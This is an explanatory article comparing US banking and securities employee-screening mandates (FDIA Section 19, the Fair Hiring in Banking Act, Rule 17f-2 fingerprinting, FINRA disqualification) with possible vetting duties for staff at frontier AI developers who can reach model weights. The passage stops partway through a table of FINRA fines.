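# Legally Required Employee Screening in Banking and Securities as a Precedent for AI Developers

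## What screening mandates are and why AI developers are compared with banks

A screening mandate is a law that requires an employer to check its staff for specified records, to exclude people who have them, or both. Two federal mandates cover much of American finance. Section 19 of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act bars people with certain criminal offences from working at an insured bank unless the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) consents. A 1975 amendment to the Securities Exchange Act requires securities firms to fingerprint most of their staff and submit the prints to the US Attorney General, so that the firms learn of any criminal history.

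Like banks, frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have a small number of employees who can reach something that would do serious harm in the wrong hands. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum directed the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to help willing AI companies secure their most advanced models. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) notes that the memorandum lists personnel vetting among the forms this help may take. This help is voluntary, and the financial laws are an obvious place to look for what a legal duty to screen might involve. They are a limited model, however, because they search for past crimes, while the main fear at AI developers is espionage.

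### Forbidden, permitted, required

The law may prohibit an employer from using a person's criminal record, permit it to use the record, or require it to act on the record.

In New York, the law forbids some employers to fingerprint their employees and requires others to do so. The state's labor law, in New York State Senate's *Fingerprinting of employees prohibited*, bars most private employers from demanding fingerprints as a condition of getting or keeping a job, "except as otherwise provided by law". A department store in Manhattan therefore may not fingerprint its clerks, but a brokerage across the street must fingerprint its own because a federal regulation, eCFR's *Fingerprinting of securities industry personnel*, requires it and the state law allows such exceptions.

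Permitted screening falls between the two. The employer may look into an applicant's past and decide whether to hire them, within the limits of other employment law, but it bears the legal risk if a rejected applicant challenges the decision. A mandate removes that discretion. Under Section 19 of the *Federal Deposit Insurance Act*, anyone who knowingly violates the section risks a fine of up to $1 million for each day of the violation, up to five years in prison, or both.

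These positions depend on the particular record and job, so one employer can be in all of them at once. A bank must turn away an applicant with a recent conviction for embezzlement. It may decide how much weight to give a conviction for assault, which involves no dishonesty. Depending on the city, it may have to wait until late in the hiring process to ask about the assault conviction.

A mandate also benefits employers by giving them legal cover for checks they might otherwise have to limit or forgo. For a company that already wants to vet its staff closely, that cover may outweigh the burden of complying.

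### What the limits on screening protect

Two families of law keep employers from screening as they please, and they guard different interests.

A fair-chance law is a state or local law that limits when an employer may ask about criminal history and how it may use the answer. Such laws are also called "ban the box" laws, after the box on application forms that people with convictions had to tick. They usually require the employer to consider an applicant's qualifications before asking about convictions. National Law Review's *Ban-the-Box Measures Headed for the Financial Services Industry* (2024) explains that this keeps criminal history alone from deciding the outcome. Legislatures passed these laws to remove barriers to work for people with convictions, whose applications could be rejected before anyone read past the ticked box. An applicant who reaches an interview can explain that the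 offence was long ago or has no bearing on the job. Many states and cities now have such a law, and a federal version covers federal agencies and contractors acting on their behalf. Most contain broad exceptions for jobs where another law requires a background check, so whether a check is required or only permitted matters a great deal in practice.

Banks have accepted part of the reasoning. When Congress narrowed Section 19 in 2022, two industry associations, the Bank Policy Institute and the Financial Services Forum, supported the change. They wrote that shutting out rehabilitated people would harm those people while doing "little to nothing to protect banks or their customers", as quoted in National Law Review.

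Background-report laws govern the reports on applicants that employers buy from outside firms. The best known is the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act. California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act also matters here because most frontier AI developers are headquartered there. It requires an employer that commissions an investigative report to tell the applicant in writing what the inquiry will cover, obtain written authorization, and let the applicant request a copy.

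Applicants have an interest in knowing what others have written about them. An outside firm may confuse two people with the same name or pass on a rumour, and applicants cannot correct a report they never see. The right to see the report causes little trouble when it lists convictions, but a good deal when it assesses whether the applicant might be working for a foreign government. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, an organization that works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the California requirements can prevent companies from running foreign-influence checks, since a counterintelligence assessment should not be shared with its subject. Just Security reports his testimony and suggests that Congress could override the relevant state procedures for a defined set of sensitive AI roles, leaving the protections otherwise unchanged.

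### How the two financial mandates arose

The Federal Deposit Insurance Act took effect on 21 September 1950. Its best-known change raised the insured amount from $5,000 to $10,000 per depositor. The Act also barred anyone convicted of an offence involving dishonesty or breach of trust from serving as a director, officer or employee of an insured bank without the FDIC's written consent. A bank that wilfully broke this rule owed a penalty of up to $100 a day. The employment bar was a minor clause by comparison with the insurance increase, and the opening chapter of the *Annual Report of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation* (1951) does not mention it in its review of the Act's main changes.

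The FDIC was certainly concerned about theft by bank staff in 1950. Four insured banks needed its money that year, and at three of them the direct cause was large thefts by officers or employees. Those thefts totaled more than ten times the three banks' insurance against employee theft. Other local banks took over the deposits. The FDIC paid out about $3.2 million to make this possible and expected to lose nearly $1.4 million of it. The bar was therefore probably meant to keep thieves off the payroll, though the FDIC looked to other protections, urging banks to buy adequate insurance, tighten their internal controls and keep their directors watchful.

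For the next eighteen years the FDIC's board judged each request for consent on its own facts, and it issued general guidelines only in September 1968. There was already a tension between protecting deposits and letting people with convictions back into work, and one reason the board gave for the guidelines was that banks would probably take part in new federal and state programmes to hire and retrain the long-term unemployed, some of whom had criminal records.

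In 1989 Congress extended the prohibition from directors, officers and employees to anyone who takes part in a bank's affairs, directly or indirectly, and replaced the $100 penalty with the million-dollar fines and prison terms that still apply. A 1990 act extended it to people who had avoided a conviction by entering a pretrial diversion programme, and a 1992 act added money laundering to the offences covered, according to the legislative notes reprinted by CustomsMobile. The Fair Hiring in Banking Act of December 2022 then narrowed the prohibition by removing many older and lesser offences, and the FDIC's matching rules took effect in October 2024, according to the FDIC's *Fair Hiring in Banking Act Report to Congress*.

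The securities mandate was a response to the loss and theft of paper share certificates in the late 1960s, when trading grew faster than the clerical departments that handled it. Average daily volume on the New York Stock Exchange rose from ten million shares in 1967 to thirteen million in 1968, and the industry added 6,000 employees in 1968. Lost or stolen securities rose from slightly over $9 million in 1966 to $37 million in both 1967 and 1968. These figures come from *Thom v. New York Stock Exchange* (Weinfeld, 1969), a federal court opinion on a challenge to the law that New York passed in response.

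Securities firms already had to keep a record of their employees' arrests and convictions, but they had no dependable way to find out whether an employee had told the truth. Industry representatives had tried to arrange checks with the FBI and with the New York City police, but both efforts failed for lack of money and staff. In May 1969 the state legislature passed a law requiring fingerprints, from 1 September of that year, from everyone who worked in New York for a member firm of a national stock exchange or for an affiliated clearing company. The governor justified the law by citing "several" thefts in which new clerical employees with undisclosed criminal records had helped. This does not show that such people were responsible for most of the missing $37 million.

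A lawyer, a computer programmer and an executive dining room employee sued. None of them handled securities, and they argued that the state had no rational basis for fingerprinting them. Weinfeld dismissed the case in November 1969. He reasoned that a person who never touches a certificate may still know where the certificates are, tell a thief, or find a buyer. The plaintiffs had also proposed a different remedy, a central depository that would make it unnecessary to move paper shares. Weinfeld left that choice to the legislature.

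In a letter about a bill then before Congress, the New York Stock Exchange (1970) supported a nationwide fingerprinting duty. It suggested sending the prints to the Attorney General instead of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets, and letting the SEC exempt categories of staff. The law Congress eventually passed includes both features. The exchange's support makes sense given the failed approach to the FBI, since a legal duty would give firms the checks they had been unable to arrange themselves.

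Between 1971 and 1974, a Senate subcommittee heard testimony that organized crime was profiting from stolen certificates, partly because the financial industry had no easy way to identify risky staff. Congress added the fingerprinting duty in the Securities Acts Amendments of 4 June 1975, and the SEC adopted the implementing rule on 16 March 1976. The SEC's *Retention of Fingerprint Cards* (2024) gives the rule's purposes as identifying people with records of serious offences, informing employers' decisions, and deterring people with criminal records from applying.

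### The comparison with AI developers

An insider threat is the danger that someone with legitimate access to an organization's assets will use that access to steal, leak or sabotage them. The clerk who walked out with share certificates in 1968 was an example. At an AI developer, the closest equivalent to the certificates is the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the safeguards that the developer placed around it.

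In both industries, people outside the firm bear much of the damage. The three banks robbed by their own staff in 1950 passed a large part of the cost to the deposit insurance fund. If someone stole the weights of a model capable of helping with cyberattacks or weapons, most victims of its misuse would be strangers to the developer. An employer that bears only part of a loss has too little reason to spend money preventing it, which is the best general argument for requiring screening by law instead of leaving it to each firm's judgment. The argument is in one respect stronger for AI, because an insurer can replace stolen money but nobody can recall a copied file.

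The industries differ in how widely the danger is spread through the workforce, or at least in how lawmakers and commentators have seen it. In 1969, New York fingerprinted securities firms' dining-room staff as well as their traders. The current federal rule is narrower. It lets firms exempt people who do not sell securities, have no regular access to securities, money or the original books, and do not supervise anyone who does. Just Security goes further in separating employees by risk, proposing several levels of screening for foreign employees at AI developers. Most would need only a check of their legal status and of government lists. Those who work with unreleased models, or test them for dangerous biological or cyber abilities, would face a closer review. The few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards would face the strictest review.

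The closer reviews that Just Security describes ask about regular travel to certain countries, continuing contact with those countries' agents or nationals, business ties and financial vulnerability. The article takes these questions from export-control rules and government security clearances, and does not draw on banking law. A fingerprint search provides no information on any of these subjects. It may still identify a fraudster who would sell model weights for money, which is useful, but a researcher whom a foreign intelligence service has recruited or pressured may have no criminal record.

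A statute requiring AI developers to conduct counterintelligence vetting could follow the form of the financial mandates, but it would need its own justification for the intrusion. Weinfeld found it easy to uphold New York's law because fingerprinting merely verified facts that employers were already entitled to ask for and, in the Supreme Court's words, involved "none of the probing into an individual's private life and thoughts" that comes with police questioning or a search. Counterintelligence vetting consists largely of such probing, since it looks for foreign ties, undisclosed income or pressure that could lead a person to spy.

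## Which criminal records bar people from banking and securities jobs

Some criminal records can bar a person from working at a bank or a brokerage, but not both. In banking, Section 19 applies to crimes involving dishonesty, breach of trust or money laundering, though since 2022 most of these no longer disqualify a person after a few years. Securities law applies to every felony, the more serious class of crime in American law, but only for ten years. It also covers people with no criminal record if a court or regulator has acted against them for breaking financial rules.

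### Who takes part in a bank's affairs

Section 19, as it now stands in *Title 12* of the U.S. Code, bars anyone with a covered offence from becoming or remaining an "institution-affiliated party" of an insured bank, owning or controlling one, or otherwise participating in its affairs. The FDIC's rule *Fair Hiring in Banking Act* (2024) explains that this covers all directors, officers and employees, whatever their job, as well as people who are employees in practice but not in name.

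For everyone else, whether Section 19 applies depends on how much influence the person has over the bank's management or affairs. An officer of an affiliated company is covered if they are in a position to influence the bank. An independent contractor normally is not. A technician from an outside firm who maintains the bank's computers would therefore usually not be covered, even with access to every customer's file, although a cook on the bank's payroll would be. This would be a poor dividing line for an AI developer, because a contractor with no say in management may still be able to copy model weights.

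The rule sets numerical limits for owners. A person controls a bank if they can vote 25 percent of its shares, or 10 percent if nobody else can vote more or if the bank has registered its securities under the Exchange Act. The limits also apply to people who act together. Anyone with a disqualifying record who exceeds the limits must sell the excess unless the FDIC consents. The same prohibitions extend to companies that own banks, where the Federal Reserve Board takes the FDIC's place.

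### What counts as a covered offence

Under Section 19, an offence involves dishonesty if the offender cheats or defrauds someone, or wrongfully takes another person's property in breach of a criminal law. An offence also qualifies if the law defines it as dishonest or requires prosecutors to prove dishonesty. The statute does not define breach of trust, but the FDIC's rule defines it as misusing property held in a fiduciary or official capacity, or misusing the position itself to do something wrongful. A treasurer who spends a charity's money on a holiday commits a breach of trust, and an official who abuses an office without touching public funds may also commit one.

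The FDIC classifies a crime by its elements, or by what courts have held about them, rather than by the circumstances. If someone is convicted of assault for hitting a colleague in a quarrel over stolen money, the stolen money doesn't affect the classification, because theft is not an element of assault. This makes the test fairly predictable, but it ignores much of what the person did.

The FDIC's rule also covers foreign convictions. One commenter on the draft wanted them left out because banks would struggle to investigate crimes abroad. The FDIC kept them, reasoning that an employer might otherwise never learn of a relevant offence.

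A conviction still triggers the bar if it is under appeal or the person has been pardoned. In the FDIC's view, a pardon typically cancels the punishment but leaves the finding of guilt in place. Arrests, pending charges, acquittals and court findings that a minor is a juvenile delinquent do not trigger the bar.

In a pretrial diversion programme, the prosecutor suspends or drops the charges if the accused agrees to repay the victim, undergo treatment or do community service. Entering such a programme for a covered offence on or after 29 November 1990 has the same effect as a conviction, even if the charge is later dismissed. This rule is probably meant to stop an employee who steals from a bank and repays the money from returning to banking at once.

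Section 19 can produce odd results. Suppose two tellers are charged with embezzlement. One pleads guilty instead to disorderly conduct, which involves no element of dishonesty, so Section 19 does not apply to him. The other agrees to repay the money through a diversion programme. She is never convicted, but she needs the FDIC's consent to work at a bank.

### Bank crimes with a ten-year minimum

For certain federal crimes, the FDIC may not give its consent until ten years after the conviction or diversion agreement became final. These crimes include bank fraud, bribery of bank staff, embezzlement by bank employees, false entries in bank records, false statements on loan applications, obstruction of a bank examination, money laundering, and conspiracy to commit any of the listed crimes. Mail and wire fraud are included only if they affect a financial institution. During the ten years, only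 the sentencing court can make an exception, and only if the FDIC files a motion and the court finds that an exception would serve the interest of justice.

After the ten years, the FDIC may consent to the person working in banking, but the bar remains until it does. The exclusions for old, youthful and minor offences do not apply to the listed crimes.

This severity reflects what the FDIC regards as the main purpose of Section 19, to protect insured banks and, through them, the deposit insurance fund. Someone who cheats pensioners of their savings by mail, without affecting any bank, can work at a bank seven years later, but someone with a federal conviction for exaggerating their income on a mortgage application would still need the FDIC's consent then. Because the list includes only federal offences, eligibility can also depend on whether state or federal prosecutors bring the case. A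 teller convicted of stealing from the till may be eligible after seven years if the conviction was in a state court, but not if it was federal.

### What the 2022 Act removed

Since the Fair Hiring in Banking Act took effect on 23 December 2022, an offence outside the ten-year list stops barring a person from banking jobs seven years after it occurred, or five years after their release from prison for it, if that comes sooner.

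The FDIC counts the seven years from the last day of the misconduct. Two commenters wanted it to use the date of the plea, conviction or diversion agreement, since background reports tend to give dates of arrest, conviction or release but not of the crime itself. The FDIC kept to what it saw as the plain meaning of "occurred" and pointed out that a conviction date is often enough, because the crime must be at least as old as the conviction. If a person has several covered offences, the seven years for all of them start from the latest one.

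Under these periods, a person who went to prison can become eligible sooner than one who did not. Suppose two people commit the same theft in January 2020, and one leaves prison in January 2021 while the other receives probation. The former prisoner becomes eligible for a bank job in January 2026, and the person who received probation in January 2027. The FDIC acknowledged that such cases could arise and attributed them to the wording of the Act. Read literally, the Act also lets someone who served eight years for a fraud outside the ten-year list join a bank on the day of release, because more than seven years have passed since the crime.

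For offences committed at age 21 or younger, the wait is 30 months from the date on the court's sentencing order. The person doesn't have to have finished the sentence, so someone on five years' probation can become eligible halfway through it.

Misdemeanours, the less serious class of crime, have a separate exclusion. A misdemeanour no longer counts as an offence involving dishonesty once a year has passed since the person committed it, not counting time in prison. The statute measures that year back from the day the person applies for the FDIC's consent, even though someone who qualifies for the exclusion no longer needs that consent. The exclusion applies only to the definition of dishonesty, so a misdemeanour that involves a breach of trust or money laundering appears to remain covered for longer.

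The Act also directs the FDIC to exempt minor offences by rule, and it sets some of the conditions for exemption itself. The following exemptions are now in force.

| Offence | Size limit | Waiting time | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor offences in general | Maximum penalty of three years' confinement and/or a $3,500 fine; no more than three days served in jail | None for one offence; three years from each conviction or diversion if there are two (18 months if the person was 21 or younger both times) | No more than two covered offences; sentence completed; victim not an insured bank or credit union |
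| Bad cheques | $2,000 in total | None | No insured bank or credit union as payee; no more than one other minor offence |
| Simple theft | $1,225 | None for one offence; as in the first row if there are two | Victim not an insured bank or credit union; no more than one other minor offence; no burglary, forgery, robbery, identity theft or fraud |
| Fake identification, shoplifting, trespass, fare evasion, driving with an expired licence or tag | None | One year from conviction or diversion | None |

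The FDIC's *Adjusting and Indexing Certain Regulatory Thresholds* raised two of these limits on 1 January 2026, the one on fines from $2,500 and the one on thefts from $1,000, to account for inflation since the agency last set them. Both will rise with inflation again on 1 October 2027 under the eCFR's *Threshold indexing*. The bad-cheque limit stays at $2,000 because Congress wrote it into the statute. The FDIC recommended indexing it too in its December 2024 report to Congress.

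The FDIC used to treat minor offences as covered by Section 19 but automatically approved. A person with one still had to tell the bank about it and qualify for a fidelity bond, which is insurance against theft by staff. Minor offences now fall outside Section 19 altogether, so the FDIC has dropped both conditions.

A sealed or expunged conviction does not count if the court's order, or the law behind it, is meant to seal or destroy the record. This is true even if some bodies may still consult the record to assess a person's character. The Act mentions only court orders, but the FDIC extended the exclusion to records that the law seals automatically, which helps people in states where sealing a record does not require petitioning a judge.

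The treatment of drug offences changed most. For years the FDIC required an application for nearly every drug conviction beyond simple possession, because it considered trafficking and manufacturing to inherently involve dishonesty, breach of trust or money laundering. The Act removes from the category of dishonesty any offence "involving the possession of controlled substances". The FDIC reads "involving" to include at least possession with intent to distribute. One commenter in the Federal Register proceeding argued that Congress had meant only simple possession, and that banks would harm their reputations by hiring people convicted of possession with intent to distribute. The FDIC replied that Section 19 does not stop banks from rejecting such applicants. Whether other drug crimes are covered now depends on their elements, as it does for all other crimes, so a dealer convicted of laundering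 the proceeds still has a covered offence.

### Why Congress narrowed the bar

The FDIC had begun to relax the bar before Congress acted. It widened its exemption for minor offences in 2018 and again in 2020, after finding that it routinely approved applications from people with such records. It estimated that the 2020 changes would have made about a fifth of past applications unnecessary. A bar protects banks very little if the regulator lifts it for almost everyone in the group it covers, but it still takes up applicants' time and probably discourages some people from applying.

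Another argument for the Act was fairness. In *Statement of CFPB Director Rohit Chopra, Member, FDIC Board of Directors*, Chopra complained that a Wall Street bank that repeatedly breaks the law typically pays a fine equal to a small fraction of its annual profits, while regulators all too often impose lifetime bans on "low-level employees". Chopra, who headed the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, saw the Act as a step towards correcting this imbalance. He was right that the old bar had no expiry date and covered relatively minor drug offences, although the FDIC could lift it. But he gave no figures, and while the Act made banking jobs easier to get for people with records, it did not raise the fines on banks. When an advocacy group asked for tougher enforcement against bank executives, the FDIC replied that this was outside the scope of its rule.

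The Act has removed most of the cases that used to reach the FDIC. Of the 12 substantially complete applications that were pending when the Act passed or arrived afterwards, the FDIC had sent back 10 by December 2024 because the applicants no longer needed consent. The FDIC advised Congress against removing any more offences. It will be hard to establish whether the change has led to more theft. One commenter asked the FDIC to collect figures on reoffending among bank employees, but it declined, saying that gathering them from thousands of banks would be impracticable.

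### Statutory disqualification in the securities industry

The equivalent status in securities law is statutory disqualification, defined in section 3(a)(39) of the Securities Exchange Act. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a self-regulatory organization supervised by the SEC, applies it to the brokerage firms it oversees. A disqualified person may not work for a member firm in any capacity unless the firm obtains approval. This includes clerical staff who hold no licence to sell securities.

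In securities, any felony disqualifies a person for ten years from the date of conviction. BrokeAndBroker's *Drinking, Driving, Felonies, and a Wall Street Regulatory Head-On Collision* describes a representative who was disqualified for a felony, apparently drunk driving. According to the settlement document, the representative stayed with the firm for about three years and eight months while disqualified. Section 19 would not have barred the representative from working at a bank, because drunk driving has no element of dishonesty.

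Misdemeanours disqualify people for the same ten years, but only if they are on a list in the U.S. Code. The list covers misdemeanours that involve the purchase or sale of securities, false oaths, false reports, bribery, perjury, burglary, theft, robbery, extortion, forgery, counterfeiting or embezzlement. Equivalent convictions in foreign courts also count.

The rest of the definition does not require a crime, so it has no parallel in Section 19. A court injunction against unlawful securities or investment-banking activity disqualifies a person however old it is, so a civil order from the 1990s can still disqualify someone when a felony conviction from 2010 no longer does. A person is also disqualified by a current suspension or by a bar from the SEC, the commodity futures regulator or a self-regulatory organization, even if the bar allows the person to reapply. The other grounds include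 certain false statements to regulators, findings that a person wilfully broke securities law, and failure to supervise someone else who broke it.

A person is also disqualified from securities work if a state insurance commission or a federal banking agency bars them from its own industry by a final order. The automatic bar under Section 19 does not appear to be such an order, since it follows from the conviction without any agency decision. A person who loses a bank job under Section 19 is therefore disqualified from securities work only if the conviction, or some other event, is on the securities list.

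Congress and FINRA do not appear to have relaxed the criminal part of this definition since 2022. The felony rule dates from November 1990, when Congress extended disqualification to all felonies within the past ten years (FINRA's *Notice To Members 91-16*). FINRA described the rule in the same terms in April 2024 and July 2026, and the Code still contained the ten-year period in December 2025. Smaller amendments to other parts of the definition are possible, but these texts contain nothing comparable to the Fair Hiring in Banking Act.

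### Three people under both laws

Suppose that three people apply in October 2026 for clerical jobs at a bank and at a brokerage.

One of them has a felony conviction from March 2025 for possessing cocaine. Section 19 does not apply to her, so the bank can hire her without a waiting period, though it may choose not to. The brokerage cannot employ her before March 2035 without approval, even to file documents. If her conviction were for a misdemeanour, she could work there too, because drug possession is not among the listed misdemeanours. Her eligibility may therefore depend on whether her state classes the offence as a felony or a misdemeanour.

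The next applicant stole tools worth $3,000 from a building site in June 2018, when he was 20, and was convicted and sentenced that November. Under the provision for young offenders, the offence stopped restricting his employment at banks in May 2021, 30 months after his sentence. Without that provision, the restriction would have ended in June 2025, seven years after the theft. The brokerage needs approval to hire him until November 2028. The ten-year rule applies whether his crime was a felony or a misdemeanour, because theft is on the misdemeanour list, and FINRA's account of the rule contains no exception for youth.

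The third is a former loan officer whose conviction for bank fraud became final in October 2020. No bank can employ her today, and the FDIC cannot consent before October 2030 unless the sentencing court makes an exception. The brokerage also needs approval to hire her, but it can ask for it now. In October 2030 the conviction will stop disqualifying her from securities work, although an injunction or a banking regulator's order from the same case could keep her out for longer. She will always need the FDIC's consent to work at a bank.

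Banking law is therefore more lenient towards the first two applicants and harsher towards the third, mainly because who needs permission under Section 19 depends on the nature of the crime. Securities law requires nearly everyone with a recent felony to ask for permission, and FINRA weighs the nature of the offence only when it decides whether to grant it. The laws also differ partly because Congress tightened both in November 1990 but loosened only the banking law in 2022.

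A legislature adapting either law for AI developers would need to check which crimes it covers. Section 19 would probably cover a conviction for stealing trade secrets, because the crime involves wrongfully taking property, but it is not on the ten-year list and would stop counting after seven years. Section 19 might not cover exporting advanced chips without the required licence, since a person can do that without cheating anyone or taking anything. Under the securities rule, a felony conviction for either crime, or for drunk driving, would disqualify a person for ten years.

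## How employers must check, and how they get FBI records

A bar on employing people with certain records has no effect until the employer learns of the record. A bank must look into each applicant's history, but it may decide how. A securities firm must fingerprint most of its staff and send the prints to the Attorney General, so that the FBI can check them against its criminal records. Banks and securities firms can get FBI records only because Congress has passed laws allowing it, and most private employers have no such law.

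### The inquiry a bank must make

Since October 2024, the FDIC's rule has required banks to make a "reasonable, documented inquiry" into an applicant's history to avoid hiring someone with a covered offence by mistake. The earlier wording, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2023), was only that banks "should" make a reasonable inquiry, with no mention of documenting it.

The FDIC has declined to define "reasonable". In 2020 it said that suitable procedures would vary by bank and that each bank's business judgment was the best guide, and it reaffirmed this in the Federal Register in 2024. One commenter had asked it to specify that banks must verify the age of a conviction, but it did not prescribe a procedure for this either. If the conviction date does not show whether an offence still counts, the bank may need to find out when the misconduct ended, perhaps by reading the court file.

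A bank might therefore use a questionnaire, a report from a background-check company, an FBI record check, or some combination of them. The FDIC does not prescribe any of these, so a bank that relied on a questionnaire alone would have to be ready to defend that choice to its examiners. When someone applies for the FDIC's consent, however, Congress requires the agency to rely mainly on the person's FBI record and to let the person review that record for accuracy.

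A bank that knowingly employs someone barred by Section 19 can be fined up to $1 million a day. The law also forbids the barred person to take the job, so an applicant who conceals a conviction risks the same fine and prison term as a manager who ignores one.

A bank that searched sensibly and missed a conviction has not knowingly broken the law, and its record of the inquiry is the obvious evidence of that. If banks only had to avoid knowing violations, they would have a reason not to look. The duty to inquire removes much of that incentive, because a bank that never looked has broken the FDIC's rule even if it has hired no one with a covered offence.

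### Who must give fingerprints at a securities firm

Section 17(f)(2) of the Securities Exchange Act leaves employers much less discretion. The SEC's Rule 17f-2 (eCFR) applies to brokers, dealers and members of the national stock exchanges. It also applies to transfer agents, which keep the registers of who owns a company's shares, and to clearing agencies, which settle trades. The duty covers their partners, directors and officers as well as employees.

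Whether employees must give fingerprints depends on the work they do, not on whether they are registered, meaning licensed to sell securities. A payments clerk with no licence must give them because the job involves regular access to money, and so must the clerk's supervisor.

Unregistered staff can outnumber registered staff. FINRA (2024) counted about 784 registered representatives and 1,759 "non-registered fingerprint employees" at SG Americas Securities, a brokerage in New York.

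A firm may claim an exemption from fingerprinting for employees who do not sell securities, do not regularly handle securities, money or the original books, and do not supervise anyone who does. To do so, it must keep a document entitled "Notice Pursuant to Rule 17f-2". The notice must identify the exempt staff by department or position, describe their duties, and describe the security measures that keep people without fingerprints on file away from the securities, money and books. The firm does not need the SEC's approval in advance, but the SEC can reject the exemption, and examiners can ask to see the notice.

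The rule also has narrower exemptions. Staff of a transfer agent are exempt if they have no part in its transfer work. A brokerage that sells only mutual funds and certain similar products can exempt even its salespeople if they have no regular access to securities, money or books. It must carry insurance against theft and fraud by the people it exempts, and meet a few other conditions. This exemption fits the rule's origin in the theft of paper certificates, since these products ordinarily come without them. A person is also exempt if the FBI still cannot read their fingerprints after the firm has tried in good faith three times.

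Firms must keep the processed fingerprint card, or a substitute record, along with anything the FBI sent back. These records must stay at the firm's principal office for at least three years after the person leaves, although a self-regulatory organization such as FINRA may store them for the firm.

Rule 17f-2 covers taking fingerprints, submitting them and keeping the results. The need to compare those results with the list of disqualifying events comes from the ban on employing disqualified people and from FINRA's rules on supervision. A firm can therefore fingerprint its staff on time and still fail to screen them, as J.P. Morgan and Citigroup did.

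### The route from the applicant to the FBI and back

Suppose a brokerage hires a clerk to process customers' payments. The SEC lets firms submit employees' fingerprints through a self-regulatory organization, and FINRA's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) About Fingerprint Processing* describes what happens to the prints.

Before taking the clerk's fingerprints, the brokerage must tell her in writing how the FBI will use them. It must also give her the FBI's privacy statement and instructions for seeing and correcting her record, and get her written consent. She can then give her prints at a vendor's collection site or on a scanner in the brokerage's own office.

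The prints then go to First Advantage Biometrics, formerly Sterling Identity, which is a channeler, a private firm that the FBI has approved to send it fingerprints. If a vendor took the prints, it has 28 days to send them on, and it must delete its copy when the FBI's result arrives or after 30 days, whichever comes first. The channeler rejects images that are smudged, faint or partial, and the clerk must then give her prints again.

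The channeler forwards acceptable fingerprints to the FBI, which compares them with its criminal-history files and typically replies within 48 hours. The result appears in CRD, FINRA's registration database, where authorized staff at the brokerage can read it. FINRA does not email the firm when a result arrives, so someone there has to check CRD. The FBI charges $13 per search, up from $10 before 1 October 2026, and FINRA and the vendors add their own fees.

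If the FBI cannot read the clerk's prints, perhaps because the ridges on her fingers have worn down, the firm must submit a new set. After a third failure, FINRA can ask the FBI to search by name instead, but only if at least one of the attempts turned up possible matches.

Staff abroad are harder to fingerprint. Being a foreign national or living in another country does not exempt a person, but vendors may not collect or handle prints taken outside the United States and its territories. The firm must instead have the person's prints inked on a FINRA-approved card and mail it to FINRA in Maryland, which forwards it to the channeler in Oregon. FINRA asks for at least two weeks' notice of any batch of more than 500 cards.

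A firm cannot use the same set of prints for another search, so if the clerk moves to a different brokerage, that brokerage has to take new ones. FINRA's programme also does not accept prints collected for another purpose. However, Rule 17f-2 lets a firm count a check that another law required for the person's present job, as long as the Attorney General has processed the prints and the firm keeps the records. The FBI published a new policy on reusing prints in January 2026, but in August FINRA was still waiting for guidance on it and told firms to change nothing.

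### Why an employer needs a law to get FBI records

An ordinary company cannot send an applicant's fingerprints to the FBI and ask for their criminal history. The FBI may share these records for employment purposes only where federal law allows it. A federal regulation, *Exchange of FBI identification records* (28 CFR 50.12), lists the main recipients, which include insured banks, parts of the securities industry, associations that oversee futures traders, and nuclear power plants, but not AI developers.

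Public Law 92-544, passed in 1972, allows the FBI to exchange records with officials of federally chartered or insured banks "to promote or maintain the security of those institutions". It does not require banks to request those records, so a bank can satisfy Section 19 without contacting the FBI. In securities, section 17(f)(2) requires firms to submit fingerprints and also lets them see the results.

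Public Law 92-544 also lets states arrange checks for employment and licensing. To do this, a state must pass a statute authorizing the checks and get the FBI director's approval. The records then go to state or local officials, and the regulation does not provide for those officials to pass them on to a private employer. This arrangement works well for occupations that need a state licence, because an agency can read the record and decide whether to grant one. It is less useful to a company that wants to read the record and decide for itself.

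The FBI has interpreted the 1972 law broadly for banks. In response to a question from the industry, the bureau's *Checks on Employees of Banks and Related Entities* allows checks on people who work for a bank's subsidiaries, holding company or contractors if they are closely involved in running the bank or have access to its restricted areas, infrastructure or assets. Holding company officials may also see the results if they take part in the bank's personnel decisions.

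A bank may therefore run FBI record checks on people whom Section 19 does not normally cover, such as an outside computer technician with access to the bank's infrastructure. If the check reveals a fraud conviction, the bank may turn the technician away, but Section 19 does not require it to.

### The right to correct a record, and what the records miss

The regulation gives some protection to people whose records the FBI releases. The employer or agency that submits a person's fingerprints must tell them that it will use the prints to check the FBI's files. Whoever decides on the job or licence must give the applicant a chance to challenge or complete the record, and must explain how to have the FBI correct it. The decision-maker "should not" refuse the job or licence because of the record until the applicant has had a reasonable time to do so or has declined. The recipient may use the record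 only for the purpose it gave when requesting it, and may not share it with outsiders.

According to the Code of Federal Regulations, applicants have these rights partly because a "lack of information" in a record may hurt them, as may the information it contains. The FBI depends on police forces and courts to report arrests and their outcomes. If a court never reports an acquittal, the applicant's record may show only the arrest. An arrest does not trigger Section 19, but a cautious bank might reject the applicant anyway unless it finds out how the case ended. Gaps can also favour the applicant, since the FBI cannot return a conviction that nobody reported to it. The regulation does not estimate how common either kind of gap is.

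Even a complete FBI record would not show everything that employers must check under the two financial laws. Securities firms must exclude people subject to certain court injunctions and regulatory bars. A search of criminal files is not designed to find these civil orders, so firms must look for them in regulators' disciplinary records. A criminal record may also lack the date of the misconduct, which banks need to apply the seven-year limit.

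Foreign convictions are a larger gap. Both laws count them, but the search covers the FBI's database, which is built mainly from American arrests. The search will probably find nothing on an employee who has always lived in India, whatever they have done there. A clean result is therefore weaker evidence about a foreign employee than about an American one, and it is harder to get.

The search also covers only the period up to the day the FBI runs it. If an employee commits a theft two years after joining a brokerage, the original result will not change, and a new search under FINRA's programme would require new fingerprints.

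### Lapses at large securities firms

FINRA has fined several large firms for failing to fingerprint or screen unregistered staff. All the firms in the table settled without admitting or denying the findings.

| Firm | Fine | Period | Unregistered people affected | Disqualified people found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J.P. Morgan Securities | $1.25 million | January 2009 to May 2017 | About 8,600 | Four |
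| Citigroup Global Markets | $1.25 million | January 2010 to May 2017 | About 10,400 | Three |
| Barclays Capital | $1.25 million | From January 2013 | 3,980 | None reported; unknown for those who had left |
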